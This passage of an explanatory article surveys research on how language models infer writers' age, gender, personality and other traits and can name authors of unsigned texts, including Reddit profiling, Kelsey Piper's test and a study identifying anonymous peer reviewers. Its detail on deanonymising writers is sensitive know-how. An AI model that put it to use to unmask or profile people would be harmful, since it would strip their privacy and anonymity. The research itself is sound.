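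The Bayesian account still has support as an approximate description. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends it to large language models in practical settings. The paper applies a single Bayesian model to both in-context learning and activation steering, in which researchers change a language model's behaviour by altering its activations.

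### Groups of authors who write alike

One objection to the strong version of the conclusion is that next-token prediction gives a network no reason to use human categories such as age or nationality. Riechers and colleagues define two texts as predictively equivalent if every continuation, of any length, has the same probability after both. An ideal predictor can treat such texts identically, even if a retired nurse in Leeds wrote one and a student in Dublin wrote the other.

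Different sets of hidden variables can also account for the same text. Shai and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences. A network therefore can't determine from its training data whether a difference in wording comes from age, education or some grouping that has no name.

The objection is right that a network may have no separate variable for age. But age can still be easy to read from its activations. Suppose a model sorts writers into three groups that continue texts differently, and that 10%, 40% and 80% of their members are over 50. If its posterior for the three groups is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the probability that the writer is over 50 is

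0.2 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.54

provided that the text reveals nothing more about age once the group is known. This is a weighted sum of the model's probabilities for the groups, which is what a linear probe calculates. A successful probe for age or gender therefore shows that the information is present, but not that the network divides people up by age or gender.

Real writers are also rarely exactly equivalent. Two people may write interchangeable product reviews but differ when they write about religion. An ideal predictor has to keep any evidence that separates them, because the difference may matter later. The network trained on RRXOR kept this kind of evidence. But a trained network may merge writers who are only similar, and distinguishing them doesn't improve its predictions if their differences would appear only after the end of the text it can process.

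### Competition for capacity

A network might also use all its limited capacity on grammar, topics and facts, which reduce its loss more, and have none left to represent the author. Similarly, Radford and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect a network trained on novels to preserve the exact sentiment of a product review. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the smallest transformer had a higher loss than a 12-layer one (1.50 compared with 1.33) and completed fewer prompts correctly (60% compared with 81%).

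The total number of bits a feature saves depends on how often it helps. If an estimate of the author saved only 0.01 bits per token, it would save 10,000 bits over a million tokens, as much as a thousand facts that each save 10 bits once. Base models learn an enormous number of facts that rarely come up, so a feature that saves a little on every token could easily be worth learning too.

The comparison is imperfect because a fact mainly takes up space in the weights, while an estimate of the author also takes up space in the activations at every position. But a useful estimate can be small. The Amazon network kept almost all its usable information about sentiment in one of 4,096 units, and the predictor in the spelling example needs only one running number.

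Limited capacity should therefore affect how well a model identifies individuals more than how well it estimates broad traits. Whether a writer is British affects predictions in a large share of documents, whereas one blogger's habits matter in very few, and the network has to store them separately for each blogger. If this is right, larger models should be better at telling individuals apart. In the earlier test on fan fiction, an 8-billion-parameter Llama was 17 percentage points more accurate than a 1-billion-parameter one, which fits this prediction. But the larger model is also better at many other things, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of capacity.

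### Probes and interventions

A probe can find information that a network never uses. This objection applies even to the 98% accuracy in Andreas's experiment. A classifier could do equally well by reading the first five propositions directly, without any language model, so a probe could also reach that accuracy on a network that had simply stored those propositions.

The interventions on the hidden state and the sentiment unit are stronger evidence because they show that these internal states can control the output. They don't show whether the network normally relies on these states to the right degree.

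Ehrlich and colleagues measured the size of the effect as well as its direction. The procedure had three steps:

1. They calculated the belief about one process that would follow from a different sequence of tokens.
2. They inserted this belief into the part of the activations that represented that process, leaving the belief about the other process alone.
3. They compared the network's new predictions with the ones that Bayes' rule gives for the altered combination of beliefs.

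The intervention closed about 98% of the gap between having no effect and matching the Bayesian prediction. When the researchers mixed the original and altered beliefs, the predictions fell in between. This suggests that the network had learned how its predictions should depend on its beliefs, instead of memorising separate cases. However, the researchers could not steer the network effectively for some of the processes they tried.

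A failed probe isn't conclusive either. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts RRXOR perfectly. It doesn't represent the belief states linearly, so a linear probe would miss them.

Researchers can't repeat Ehrlich and colleagues' comparison on ordinary text, because nobody knows exactly how likely a real author is to write a given text. The closest substitute is Gwern's wrong-author test, which measures how much the loss rises but has no Bayesian prediction to compare that rise with.

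## Age, gender and other attributes

Language models can estimate a writer's age, sex, education and several other attributes better than chance, but accuracy varies widely by attribute. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 agreed with human judgments of Reddit users' sex 98% of the time, but with judgments of their income only 63%. Models also make systematic mistakes about people who write differently from most of their group, as expected of a predictor that relies on correlations in its corpus.

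### Why these categories help prediction

Age affects what happens to people, and therefore what they write about. Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues measured this in 15.4 million Facebook messages by about 75,000 volunteers (*Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, 2013). School and homework were typical subjects for writers aged 13 to 18, college for those aged 19 to 22, jobs for those aged 23 to 29, and family for older writers. People of college age wrote about being drunk and hungover, while those a few years older wrote about beer and ale. Use of "I" declined with age, while use of "we" rose steadily after 22.

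Men and women also used different words. Women wrote "excited" and "love you" more often, while men swore and mentioned their Xbox more often. Men were more likely to put "my" before "wife" or "girlfriend" than women were to put it before "husband" or "boyfriend". A statistical model predicted a person's gender from their language alone with 91.9% accuracy.

Most of these correlations are too faint to find in a small sample. When Schwartz and colleagues repeated the gender analysis on 50 people, they found no statistically significant correlations. They found 7 with 500 people, 1,489 with 5,000, and 13,152 with 50,000. A pretraining corpus contains text from many more people, which should be enough for a base model to learn the faint correlations that janus described.

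Writers also state their age, sex or occupation outright, so the model sometimes has to predict the category itself. *SPARC* (2026) describes RedDust, a collection whose creators labelled the age, gender, profession, hobbies or family status of more than 300,000 Reddit users by searching for such statements. Suppose a comment contains the words "As a" and the next word must be either "mother" or "father". If the model gives the two words equal probability, its expected loss is 1 bit. If the earlier text has made it 90% sure of the writer's sex, and that estimate is well calibrated, its expected loss is 0.47 bits.

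These statements partly answer the objection that next-token prediction wouldn't lead a network to use human categories. People describe themselves in those categories, so a network predicts text better if it connects its estimate of the writer to words such as "mother", "retired" and "34". Like bylines, the statements also label the rest of the document.

### Age and gender in a model's activations

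In *SocioProbe*, Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) looked for age and gender in the activations of two pretrained model families, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Like base models, these learn from unlabelled text, but mostly by predicting hidden words from the text on both sides. The researchers trained probes on Trustpilot reviews whose writers had given their age and gender, and on posts from Facebook, Reddit and a fitness site, labelled with the writer's gender.

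The probes found both attributes, but worked much better on some kinds of text than on others. For the large version of RoBERTa, the average F1 score for gender was 80.7 on Facebook posts by public figures and 57.3 on posts by members of the US Congress. Politicians write more formally, so personal differences show less in their posts.

Knowledge of age and gender also required a lot of training data. Lauscher and colleagues compared RoBERTa models trained on between 1 million and about 30 billion words. Each tenfold increase up to 1 billion words raised the average F1 score by less than 3 points, but the increase from 1 billion to about 30 billion raised it by 8.6 points. Part of that jump may be due to a change of corpus, because the smaller models were trained only on Wikipedia and books. The ability to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones improved much faster, which would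 be expected if knowing grammar lowers the loss more than knowing about the writer does.

Models that were better at language in general did not encode more information about writers. The newest large DeBERTa scored about 7 points higher than the large RoBERTa on the grammar test but was no better at encoding gender and age.

As in Andreas's encyclopedia experiment, a probe's accuracy may come from the words of the text alone. In 2024, Chen and colleagues reported that probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a conversation with 94% to 98% accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested how well the wording alone predicts the same attributes, without using the model's activations. The results were almost identical. Both methods reached 98% on age, the probe reached 94% on gender compared with 92% from wording, and wording did slightly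 better on education. Language models played the users in these conversations, and such role-play tends to make the attribute obvious.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) avoided this problem in *Reading Between the Prompts*. They trained probes on short introductions in which a user either stated an attribute, such as being 16 years old, or gave no personal information. They then applied the probes to conversations in which the user never stated the attribute but mentioned foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that people stereotypically associate with a group. A probe that had learned only the words of the introductions would have had no basis for classifying these conversations.

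After six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics, the probe on Google's Gemma 2 9B classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. Both models had already been post-trained. But when the user asked directly about their own attributes, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers.

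The probes may still have picked up a direct association between, say, miso soup and the word "Asian", rather than an estimate of the user. Neplenbroek and colleagues also added an unfinished sentence about the user's race or gender before reading the activations, so the models may have made the estimate only then. But when the researchers changed the activations in the direction the probe had learned for a group, the models mentioned that group more often, so the information could affect their answers.

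*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) tested how well age can be inferred from a Qwen model's recurrent state, the running internal summary it keeps of the text. A classifier using 0.174% of the numbers in that state estimated the ages of 300 authors with an average error of 6.56 years, compared with 11.30 years for always guessing the median age. It came within five years for 47.7% of authors, compared with 24.0% for the median guess. The authors were invented profiles from SynthPAI, a collection of Reddit-style comments written by language models, so real people's ages may be harder to estimate.

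Style can be easier to detect in a model's activations than an explicit clue. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct distinguished wording typical of women from wording typical of men with 98.8% accuracy, but identified the gender of the name at the end of the message with only 71.7% accuracy. However, the probes used activations averaged over the whole text, which gives little weight to a name of one or two tokens.

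### Reddit profiles

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could infer real people's attributes from their comments. They collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, for each writer's age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the labelled attributes, and one of its first three guesses was right for 95.2%.

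GPT-4 did best on sex (97.8%), place of birth (92.7%), relationship status (91.5%) and location (86.2%). It was less accurate on age (78.3%), occupation (71.6%), education (67.8%) and income (62.5%). Larger models did better than smaller ones. Llama 2's overall accuracy was 51% with 7 billion parameters and 66% with 70 billion.

These figures measure agreement with human readers, because the researchers created the labels by reading each profile. They kept only the labels they were fairly sure about, and they chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details. About three-quarters of the original labels were in the two easiest of five grades of difficulty. The test left out any attribute that no human could find in a profile, so the 85.5% figure is weak evidence of how often a model would be right about an arbitrary Reddit user.

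GPT-4 could make some of the guesses just by reading details stated in the comments. To measure how much this helped, Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial tool that removes names, places, dates, ages and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% on the easiest labels, but only from 77.9% to 64.2% on those of middle difficulty. Its accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%. A comment can reveal a place without naming it. GPT-4 inferred that one writer lived in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre common there.

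The newer *GraphProfiler* (2026) takes its age and sex labels from tags that 208 real Reddit users had attached to their own accounts, and it removes comments that state these attributes directly. It still uses GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

### Dating profiles

Dating profiles also include attributes that the writers reported themselves. In 2024, researchers gave GPT-3.5 essays that users of the dating site OKCupid had written in 2012, averaging 300 words per person. They asked the model to choose between a few options for each attribute, such as male or female. The table compares its accuracy with that of always giving the most common answer.

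| Attribute | Most common answer | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.4% | 86% |
| Ethnicity | 60.2% | 82% |
| Education (college or not) | 55.6% | 79% |
| Age (30 or under, or over 30) | 53.2% | 66% |
| Sexual orientation | 93.0% | 67% |

The gender result did not depend much on explicit statements. When the researchers excluded profiles containing words that gave the writer's gender away, accuracy fell only from 90% to 88%. Accuracy was 80% on student essays about set topics, which were written too recently to be in the model's training data.

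GPT-3.5 did far worse on sexual orientation than guessing that every user was straight would have done. Only 7% of the users were gay or bisexual, so even if the model got all of them wrong, it must also have misclassified straight users in at least 26% of the profiles. An ideal predictor would not do this, because it would account for how common each group is.

The model's probabilities contained more information than its answers. The researchers scored them with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities and runs here from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). For sexual orientation, GPT-3.5 scored 0.42, worse than the 0.29 from using the population's proportions as the probabilities. Rescaling its probabilities to match how often they were right improved its score to 0.18. For age, the same correction improved the score from 0.53 to 0.31, compared with 0.50 for the population's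 proportions. GPT-3.5's probabilities therefore contained evidence about both attributes but were badly scaled.

### Personality

Personality is harder to infer than sex or education. Peters and Matz (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the 200 most recent Facebook updates from each of 1,000 users. The models rated each user on the Big Five traits, a standard set in psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The users had completed a 100-item questionnaire measuring the same traits.

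The average correlation between each model's ratings and the questionnaire was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. GPT-4 did best on openness (0.33) and worst on conscientiousness (0.26). A correlation of 0.31 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between people. The models had already reached much of this accuracy after 20 updates.

Other ways of judging personality don't do much better. Models trained specifically to predict these traits from Facebook posts had reached an average of 0.37. Facebook friends of 68 of the users had also rated them on a short questionnaire, and these ratings correlated with the users' own at about 0.30. The low figures may therefore be due as much to the questionnaires as to the language models. Some people's posts may also not reflect their personality, as when a talkative person writes dull updates.

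The errors differed by gender. Both models rated women higher than men on openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, although the women's own answers were not significantly higher. The models also missed the higher neuroticism that women reported. But they ranked people about equally well within each gender. Peters and Matz suggest that the bias may come from the training data or from differences in how men and women present themselves online.

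### Errors about atypical writers

Even an ideal predictor misjudges some writers. Suppose that 10% of the writers in a corpus are teenagers, and that 20% of teenagers and 60% of adults write formally. Formal texts by teenagers then make up 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of the corpus, and formal texts by adults make up 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%. The probability that a formal text is by a teenager is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.54) = 3.6%

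A predictor that guesses "adult" for every formal text is right 96.4% of the time but wrong about every teenager who writes formally. Guessing "teenager" instead would be correct for those writers but make the predictor less accurate overall. The wrong guess has little effect on word prediction at first, because the teenager's next sentence will probably be formal too, but it starts to matter if the writer mentions homework.

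Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested current models on a case of this kind. The test used only three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness, by a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. The boy wrote the most formal answer, calling happiness "a concept that has numerous interpretations". The man wrote about wanting season tickets for ice hockey. Lee chose these texts because they run against the usual association between age and formality.

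In July 2026, Lee repeatedly asked six models to match the three answers to the three writers. Random matching would match each answer correctly a third of the time. In a separate test, the models estimated each writer's age without seeing the options. An estimate for the 17-year-old boy counted as correct if it was within three years of his age or gave a range that included it.

| Model | Correct matches | Average stated confidence | Boy's text matched correctly | Boy's age estimated correctly |
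|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 33 of 36 | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 12 of 17 | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 20 of 40 | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 8 of 42 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 8 of 42 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 4 of 42 | 0% |

The three weakest models most often attributed the boy's text to the 28-year-old woman. The results don't measure how often models misjudge age in general, because 42 repetitions of one matching problem aren't 42 independent cases. Lee makes the same point and calls the work a case study. The study also has no human results for comparison, and the signed originals are missing, so nobody can check the ages against them.

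The invented rates suggest that a reasonable predictor could fail this test. Suppose a reader knows that exactly one of three texts is by a teenager and exactly one is formal. The relative weight that the teenager wrote the formal text is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.032, and the weight for each informal text is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.192. The probability that the teenager wrote the formal text is therefore 0.032 / 0.416, or 7.7%. A reader with no evidence except formality should confidently attribute the formal text to an adult.

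For the same reason, the test can't establish that the models are overconfident. A predictor that is 92% sure and right 92% of the time is well calibrated, but it will look overconfident on a text that someone chose because it is an exception. To measure calibration, a researcher would need a random sample of writers.

The texts also contained clues other than formality. Claude Fable 5 nearly always matched the boy's text correctly, perhaps because the text opens with a definition and continues with "For example", as school essays often do. Adding one sentence that told the models that writers may adapt their style to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84%, but had no detectable effect on the three weakest models.

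When the prompt described the texts as answers from a community-college biology final, Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94% to 69%. This change is harder to reconcile with good inference. Everyone has a reason to write formally in an exam, so the description should have made formality weaker evidence of age.

### What the errors mean for the argument

Mistakes about atypical writers are slight evidence for the argument when they follow real correlations in the corpus, because a model that hadn't learned how age relates to style would make errors in no particular direction. Such mistakes are evidence against the stronger claim that models perceive each writer as an individual, but the argument doesn't depend on that claim. The argument would be much weaker if, across a large random sample, models were no more accurate than always guessing the most common answer, or if their estimates didn't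 improve with more text.

Some errors show that models weigh evidence badly. A user's statement of their own gender should normally outweigh the topics they discuss. In another part of their experiment, Neplenbroek and colleagues had the simulated user state a gender at the start and then discuss topics associated with a different one. Llama 3.1 8B assigned the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of these conversations, as measured by the probe.

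A model could make this mistake by treating related clues as independent. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 people who say they are men are telling the truth, and that a user who says he is a man then mentions six interests, each three times as common among women. If the interests were independent, they would multiply the odds that the user is a woman by 3⁶ = 729, and the probability that he is a man would fall from 99.9% to 58%. But interests are correlated. A man who designs clothes is more likely than other men to enjoy sewing, so an ideal predictor would give the second interest less weight than the first. The small transformers that Shai and colleagues trained had a similar weakness early in training, when they tracked connected traits separately.

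## Naming individual writers

Language models can name many people from a single unsigned text, but mostly people who have written a lot in public. In one test on unpublished peer reviews, five models named the right reviewer between 5.4% and 55.4% of the time. The general argument explains why a model would track differences between writers, but not why it would learn anyone's name.

Suppose a corpus had no bylines, usernames, signatures or other statements about who wrote what. Inferring the author would still lower the loss, and a model might learn that two essays probably came from the same person. But it couldn't name that person, because nothing in the corpus would connect the name with the writing.

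### Names before and after a text

Real corpora contain many such connections, with the name either before or after the text. A newspaper article usually begins with the reporter's name, while an email usually ends with the sender's. As in the forum test, the model must also predict a name that comes at the end, and recognising the author can greatly reduce its loss there. If a blogger wrote one document in a million, a model that predicted the name from this proportion alone would have a loss of about 20 bits on the signature. A model that gave the name a 50% probability based on the post would have a loss of 1 bit.

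When an author's name comes after the text, a model practises naming the author directly, rather than gaining the ability as a by-product of predicting the rest of the text. Developers didn't choose this task. They collected web pages to train a model on language in general, and many of the pages had names on them.

A name at the start of a text, as in a byline, helps the model predict the text that follows. For an ideal predictor, knowing the name first saves as many bits on average as reading the text first and then predicting the name, because mutual information is symmetric. But a byline spreads the saving over the whole article, while a signature at the end concentrates it on the few tokens of the name.

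Some signatures teach a model nothing about how people write. If the sender's name also appears at the top of an email, the model can copy it from there. The model has to infer the name only when the name first appears after the text.

### The reversal curse

A model that has learned from bylines how each person writes could in principle use Bayes' rule to infer an author's name from a text, as an ideal predictor would. But a network has no built-in procedure for this calculation, and it would have to compare every author whose style it has learned before producing a single token.

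Language models often fail to reverse what they have learned, a failure that Berglund and colleagues called the "reversal curse" in 2023. After training on statements of the form "A is B", models often couldn't produce A when given B, although they could when the statement was in the prompt. Those experiments tested facts, not writing styles. By analogy, a model trained only on articles with the byline first might imitate a columnist well and still fail to name the columnist from an unsigned column.

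Researchers could test this with a small experiment. They could train a network on texts by artificial authors, putting half of the authors' names before their texts and half after, and compare how well it names the authors in each group.

### The test with the forum comment

In janus's test, the name came after the comment. LessWrong shows the username above the comment, so gpt-4-base may have seen the reverse order more often in training.

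janus also gave the model a comment from the same discussion by the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes. The model gave her name a probability of about 6%, compared with the 92% for Gwern's name after his comment (counting two spellings).

The two percentages partly reflect how prominent each writer is on the site, so the 6% isn't necessarily a failure. To allow for this, janus compared each name's probability after the writer's own comment with its probability after the other person's comment. janus repeated the test with davinci-002, a weaker base model with the same training cutoff.

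| Model | Name | Gain in nats | Increase in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-base | Gwern | 3.57 | 35 times |
| gpt-4-base | Barnes | 7.00 | 1,098 times |
| davinci-002 | Gwern | 1.43 | 4.2 times |
| davinci-002 | Barnes | 1.38 | 4.0 times |

For gpt-4-base, the gain was 5.1 bits for Gwern and 10.1 bits for Barnes, even though the model gave Barnes's name a probability of only 6%. The figures imply that the first token of Gwern's username already had a probability of about 2.4% after Barnes's comment, so it could have gained at most 5.4 bits.

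The probabilities from davinci-002 moved in the right direction for both names but stayed tiny. For Gwern's comment, gpt-4-base gave the right name 66 times as much probability as davinci-002 did, and for Barnes's, 576 times as much.

Another commenter objected that Gwern was a particularly easy case, because he had written more than 11,000 comments on LessWrong. The content also revealed the site, since gpt-4-base assigned substantial probability only to people who comment on LessWrong, even though the prompt never mentioned it.

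Comparing the two comments partly answers this objection. Both came from the same discussion, so recognising the site can't explain why each name became more probable after its own comment. But two comments are a very small sample, and the test can't show whether subject, opinions or style made the difference.

A commenter in the same discussion recalled a broader test of GPT-3 on new tweets from random accounts with more than 10,000 followers. The right account was among the model's first three guesses at least 10% of the time. After roughly allowing for tweets that mentioned the writer's own name or organisation, the commenter still guessed that the rate was about 10%.

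### Kelsey Piper's test

In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 could name her from writing she had never published. Her first post about the test, dated 17 April and reproduced by SFist (2026), mentions passages of 1,000 words. The model sometimes needed much less text, and *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (Piper, 2026) describes it naming her from 125 words of a draft political column.

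It also named her from a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. It needed about 500 words of a fantasy novel to name her. ChatGPT named her from the review and the application essay but named other writers for the rest. Gemini named other writers in the cases she reports.

To rule out the possibility that Claude was getting her name from her account, Piper used incognito mode, repeated the test through Anthropic's interface for programmers, and had a friend run it on his own computer. Account preferences did affect the results for one reader of her article. The model at first mostly suggested writers he had listed there, but after he deleted the list, it repeatedly named Piper.

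Another reader suggested that the model names Piper because its training data include records of her playing this guessing game. That would make her a likely guess for any text in such a test, much as Gwern was a likely guess for any comment on LessWrong. But Piper wrote on 17 April that she had kept the test secret until a model passed it, so public accounts of the game are an unlikely explanation.

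The model failed to name friends of Piper's who had published little under their own names. Given one friend's messages from a private chat channel, it guessed Piper and another member of the same circle. A predictor that can't recognize the real author should guess this way, giving most of the probability to the most similar writers it has learned to recognize.

Other journalists had similar results. FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, who found that Claude needed 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel to name her. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that its writer Tom Chivers repeated Piper's result with part of his 2019 book. His case is weaker evidence because the book may have been in the model's training data.

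### Unpublished peer reviews

Professional writers who test models on their own writing can't tell us how often models identify other people. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 18,677 texts. The models received one text at a time, without web access, a list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing. Lermen and colleagues (2026) studied systems with web search and candidate lists, which test more than the model's own knowledge. All the models Desai and colleagues tested were post-trained assistants, so their results don't directly measure what a base model can do.

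The largest set consisted of 15,136 reviews that 3,342 people wrote for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authorship had ever become public. One of the researchers, Hal Daumé III, had access to them as a chair of the conference and ran these tests himself so that his colleagues never saw the reviews. The other sets were reviews that six volunteers had written for various conferences, and four kinds of text that appeared online after 22 September 2026. The table gives the percentage of texts for which each model named the author.

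| Texts | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 55.4 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Volunteers' reviews | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Public journal reviews | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |
| Papers on language processing | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Stories and novel excerpts | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
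| Reddit comments | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |

A random guess among the 3,342 ICML reviewers would be right 0.03% of the time, and the models didn't have the list. The scoring was fairly lenient. For the ICML reviews, it allowed abbreviated first names, and Fable 5.2's figure falls to 50.1% if names must match exactly. For papers, any co-author counted as a correct answer.

The models can't have memorised who wrote the ICML reviews, because nobody had published that information. They must have connected each review with what they had learned about the reviewer elsewhere, presumably from papers and other public writing.

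The figure for the journal reviews is low partly because many of them appear to be AI-generated. Pangram, a detector, classified 770 of the 1,559 as AI-generated, and the models named the reviewer in only 1% to 4% of those, as one would expect if the wording came from an AI. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 39.3% of the others.

### Subject and wording

A model can name a reviewer without recognising their style, for example when the reviewer cites their own papers. Reviewers did this in 106 of the journal reviews, and Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 80% of these, compared with 17% of the rest. The researchers didn't repeat the check on the ICML reviews, because it would have required a change to their ethics approval. If about 7% of the ICML reviews contained self-citations, as in the journal reviews, these could account for at most 7 of the 55 percentage points.

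Knowing who works on a subject explains part of the result for papers. Desai and colleagues took 34 recent papers that Pangram classified as human-written. Opus 5.5 named a co-author of 12% of them from five keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. The comparison isn't exact because the researchers asked who wrote the paper only when they provided the full text. In the other two tests, they asked for two people who work on the problem.

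A paper's subject helped much less in identifying its reviewers. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer 2.0% of the time from the paper's title and abstract, and 28.4% of the time from the review.

Paraphrasing also helps show whether a model identifies writers by their subject or their wording. When Gemini 4 Argon rewrote the volunteers' reviews to make their style less recognisable, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 41.2% to 15.6%. Most of its correct answers had therefore depended on the wording. On papers, accuracy fell only from 34.7% to 31.4%, so the content was usually enough to identify the writer.

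The models' explanations of their answers are less reliable evidence. On the ICML reviews, Fable 5.2's correct answers tended to mention technical reasoning or earlier research, while its wrong answers tended to describe the general format of a review. But a model can invent an explanation for a name it reached some other way. Piper found that the explanations were often nonsense even when the name was right.

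### Exposure and familiarity

Exposure is the amount of a person's writing in the pretraining corpus. The researchers couldn't measure it directly because these models' corpora are not public, so they used indirect indicators. On Reddit, they counted each account's posts and comments in the same forum over a year.

| Posts and comments | Comments tested | Named by Fable 5.2 | Named by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
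| 0 | 47 | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 12.8% | 7.2% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33.1% | 18.4% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 53.6% | 29.0% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 68.9% | 36.0% |

Fiction showed the same pattern. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote each of the 34 stories by writers with more than 10,000 ratings on Goodreads, a book review site, but only 4% of the stories by writers with no profile there.

A model could produce some of this pattern by guessing the most prominent member of each forum, since those guesses would be right more often for active users. But a model that always gave the same name for each of the 32 forums could be right about at most 32 accounts, and Fable 5.2 was right at least once about roughly 225 of the 860 accounts (26%).

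Desai and colleagues also asked the models to rate their familiarity with each name or username from 0 to 3, without showing them any text. Fable 5.2 named none of the ICML reviewers it had rated 0, but named the reviewer in 76% of reviews by people it had rated 3. On Reddit, Opus 5.5's ratings separated the accounts it could identify from the others with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the number of posts.

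The researchers counted how often each ICML reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine-learning conference in Dolma, an open corpus of training text. This count was the best indicator from outside the models, with a correlation of 0.31 with Fable 5.2's success rate for that reviewer. The correlation was 0.13 for the reviewer's number of papers and 0.11 for number of citations.

A model's rating of how familiar it is with a writer is a questionable measure of exposure, because the rating is meant to explain that same model's success. But one model's ratings also predict another's success. Gemini 4 Argon named the reviewer in 31.4% of journal reviews by people whom Opus 5.5 rated as familiar, and in 2.9% of the others. The ratings therefore seem to depend partly on how much public text there is by or about a person. They don't distinguish text by a person from text about them, so a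 famous scientist may be rated as familiar mainly because of news coverage.

A model's familiarity with a writer also doesn't guarantee that it will identify their text. Opus 5.5 rated all six volunteer reviewers as familiar but failed to name the writer of 59% of their reviews.

Texts by AI models offer a check that doesn't depend on these ratings. When a new AI model comes out, the web contains little or nothing written by it, so other models trained around that time have seen little of its writing. In a separate test, the researchers asked Fable 5.2 which AI had written each of a set of texts. It named the exact model for 64% of texts by three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. It still identified the company behind almost every text from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so the newest models, like Piper's friends, were recognisable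 by group but not as individuals.

### Naming and imitation

One experiment is relevant to the reversal curse because it tested Opus 5.5 in both directions, from a name to a text and from a text back to a name. The model wrote two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit accounts, given only the username and the forum. It then tried to name the account that each comment imitated.

Of the 166 accounts that Opus 5.5 had rated as familiar and had already identified from real comments, it correctly named 74 (45%) from at least one imitation. What it had learned about these accounts seems to help it both recognize and imitate them, although the imitations may have revealed the account through their subject rather than their style.

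Opus 5.5 was familiar with another 219 accounts but had failed to identify them from real comments. It named only 9 of them (4%) from its imitations. This doesn't show that the imitations were bad, because a model that can't recognise a person's real comments probably couldn't recognise a perfect imitation either. A separate model, or people who know the accounts well, would be a better judge.

Opus 5.5 had some knowledge of those 219 usernames but couldn't produce the username from a comment. It identified another 31 accounts from their comments without rating the accounts as familiar. We would expect both kinds of case if learning in one order transferred only partly to the other. But they could also have other causes, such as a comment that contains little evidence about its writer, or a familiarity rating just below the cutoff.

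### Reasoning and confidence

Assistants can reason in writing before they answer, and users can often set how much effort goes into that reasoning. The researchers tested different effort settings on 442 Reddit comments. For accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 38% at the highest, though there were only 19 such accounts. Accuracy hardly changed for very familiar accounts, going from 88% to 89%, and rose from zero to 8% for unfamiliar ones.

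At low effort, the model therefore failed to use some of what it had learned about these people. Reasoning may have helped by getting around the reversal curse. A model that can't go from a text to a name in one step could list some likely writers and then consider how well the text fits each one, using what it had learned from documents with the name at the top. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and longer reasoning also helps models recall other kinds of rare facts. In janus's test, by contrast, the base model had to produce the name immediately.

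Fable 5.2's stated confidence also helped predict whether its answers were right. On the texts that had appeared online, it gave a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. It was too cautious on average, with a mean confidence of 17% and an accuracy of 27%. It gave a wrong name with a confidence of 80% or more in only 0.3% of its answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was overconfident, with a mean confidence of 43% and an accuracy of 5%.

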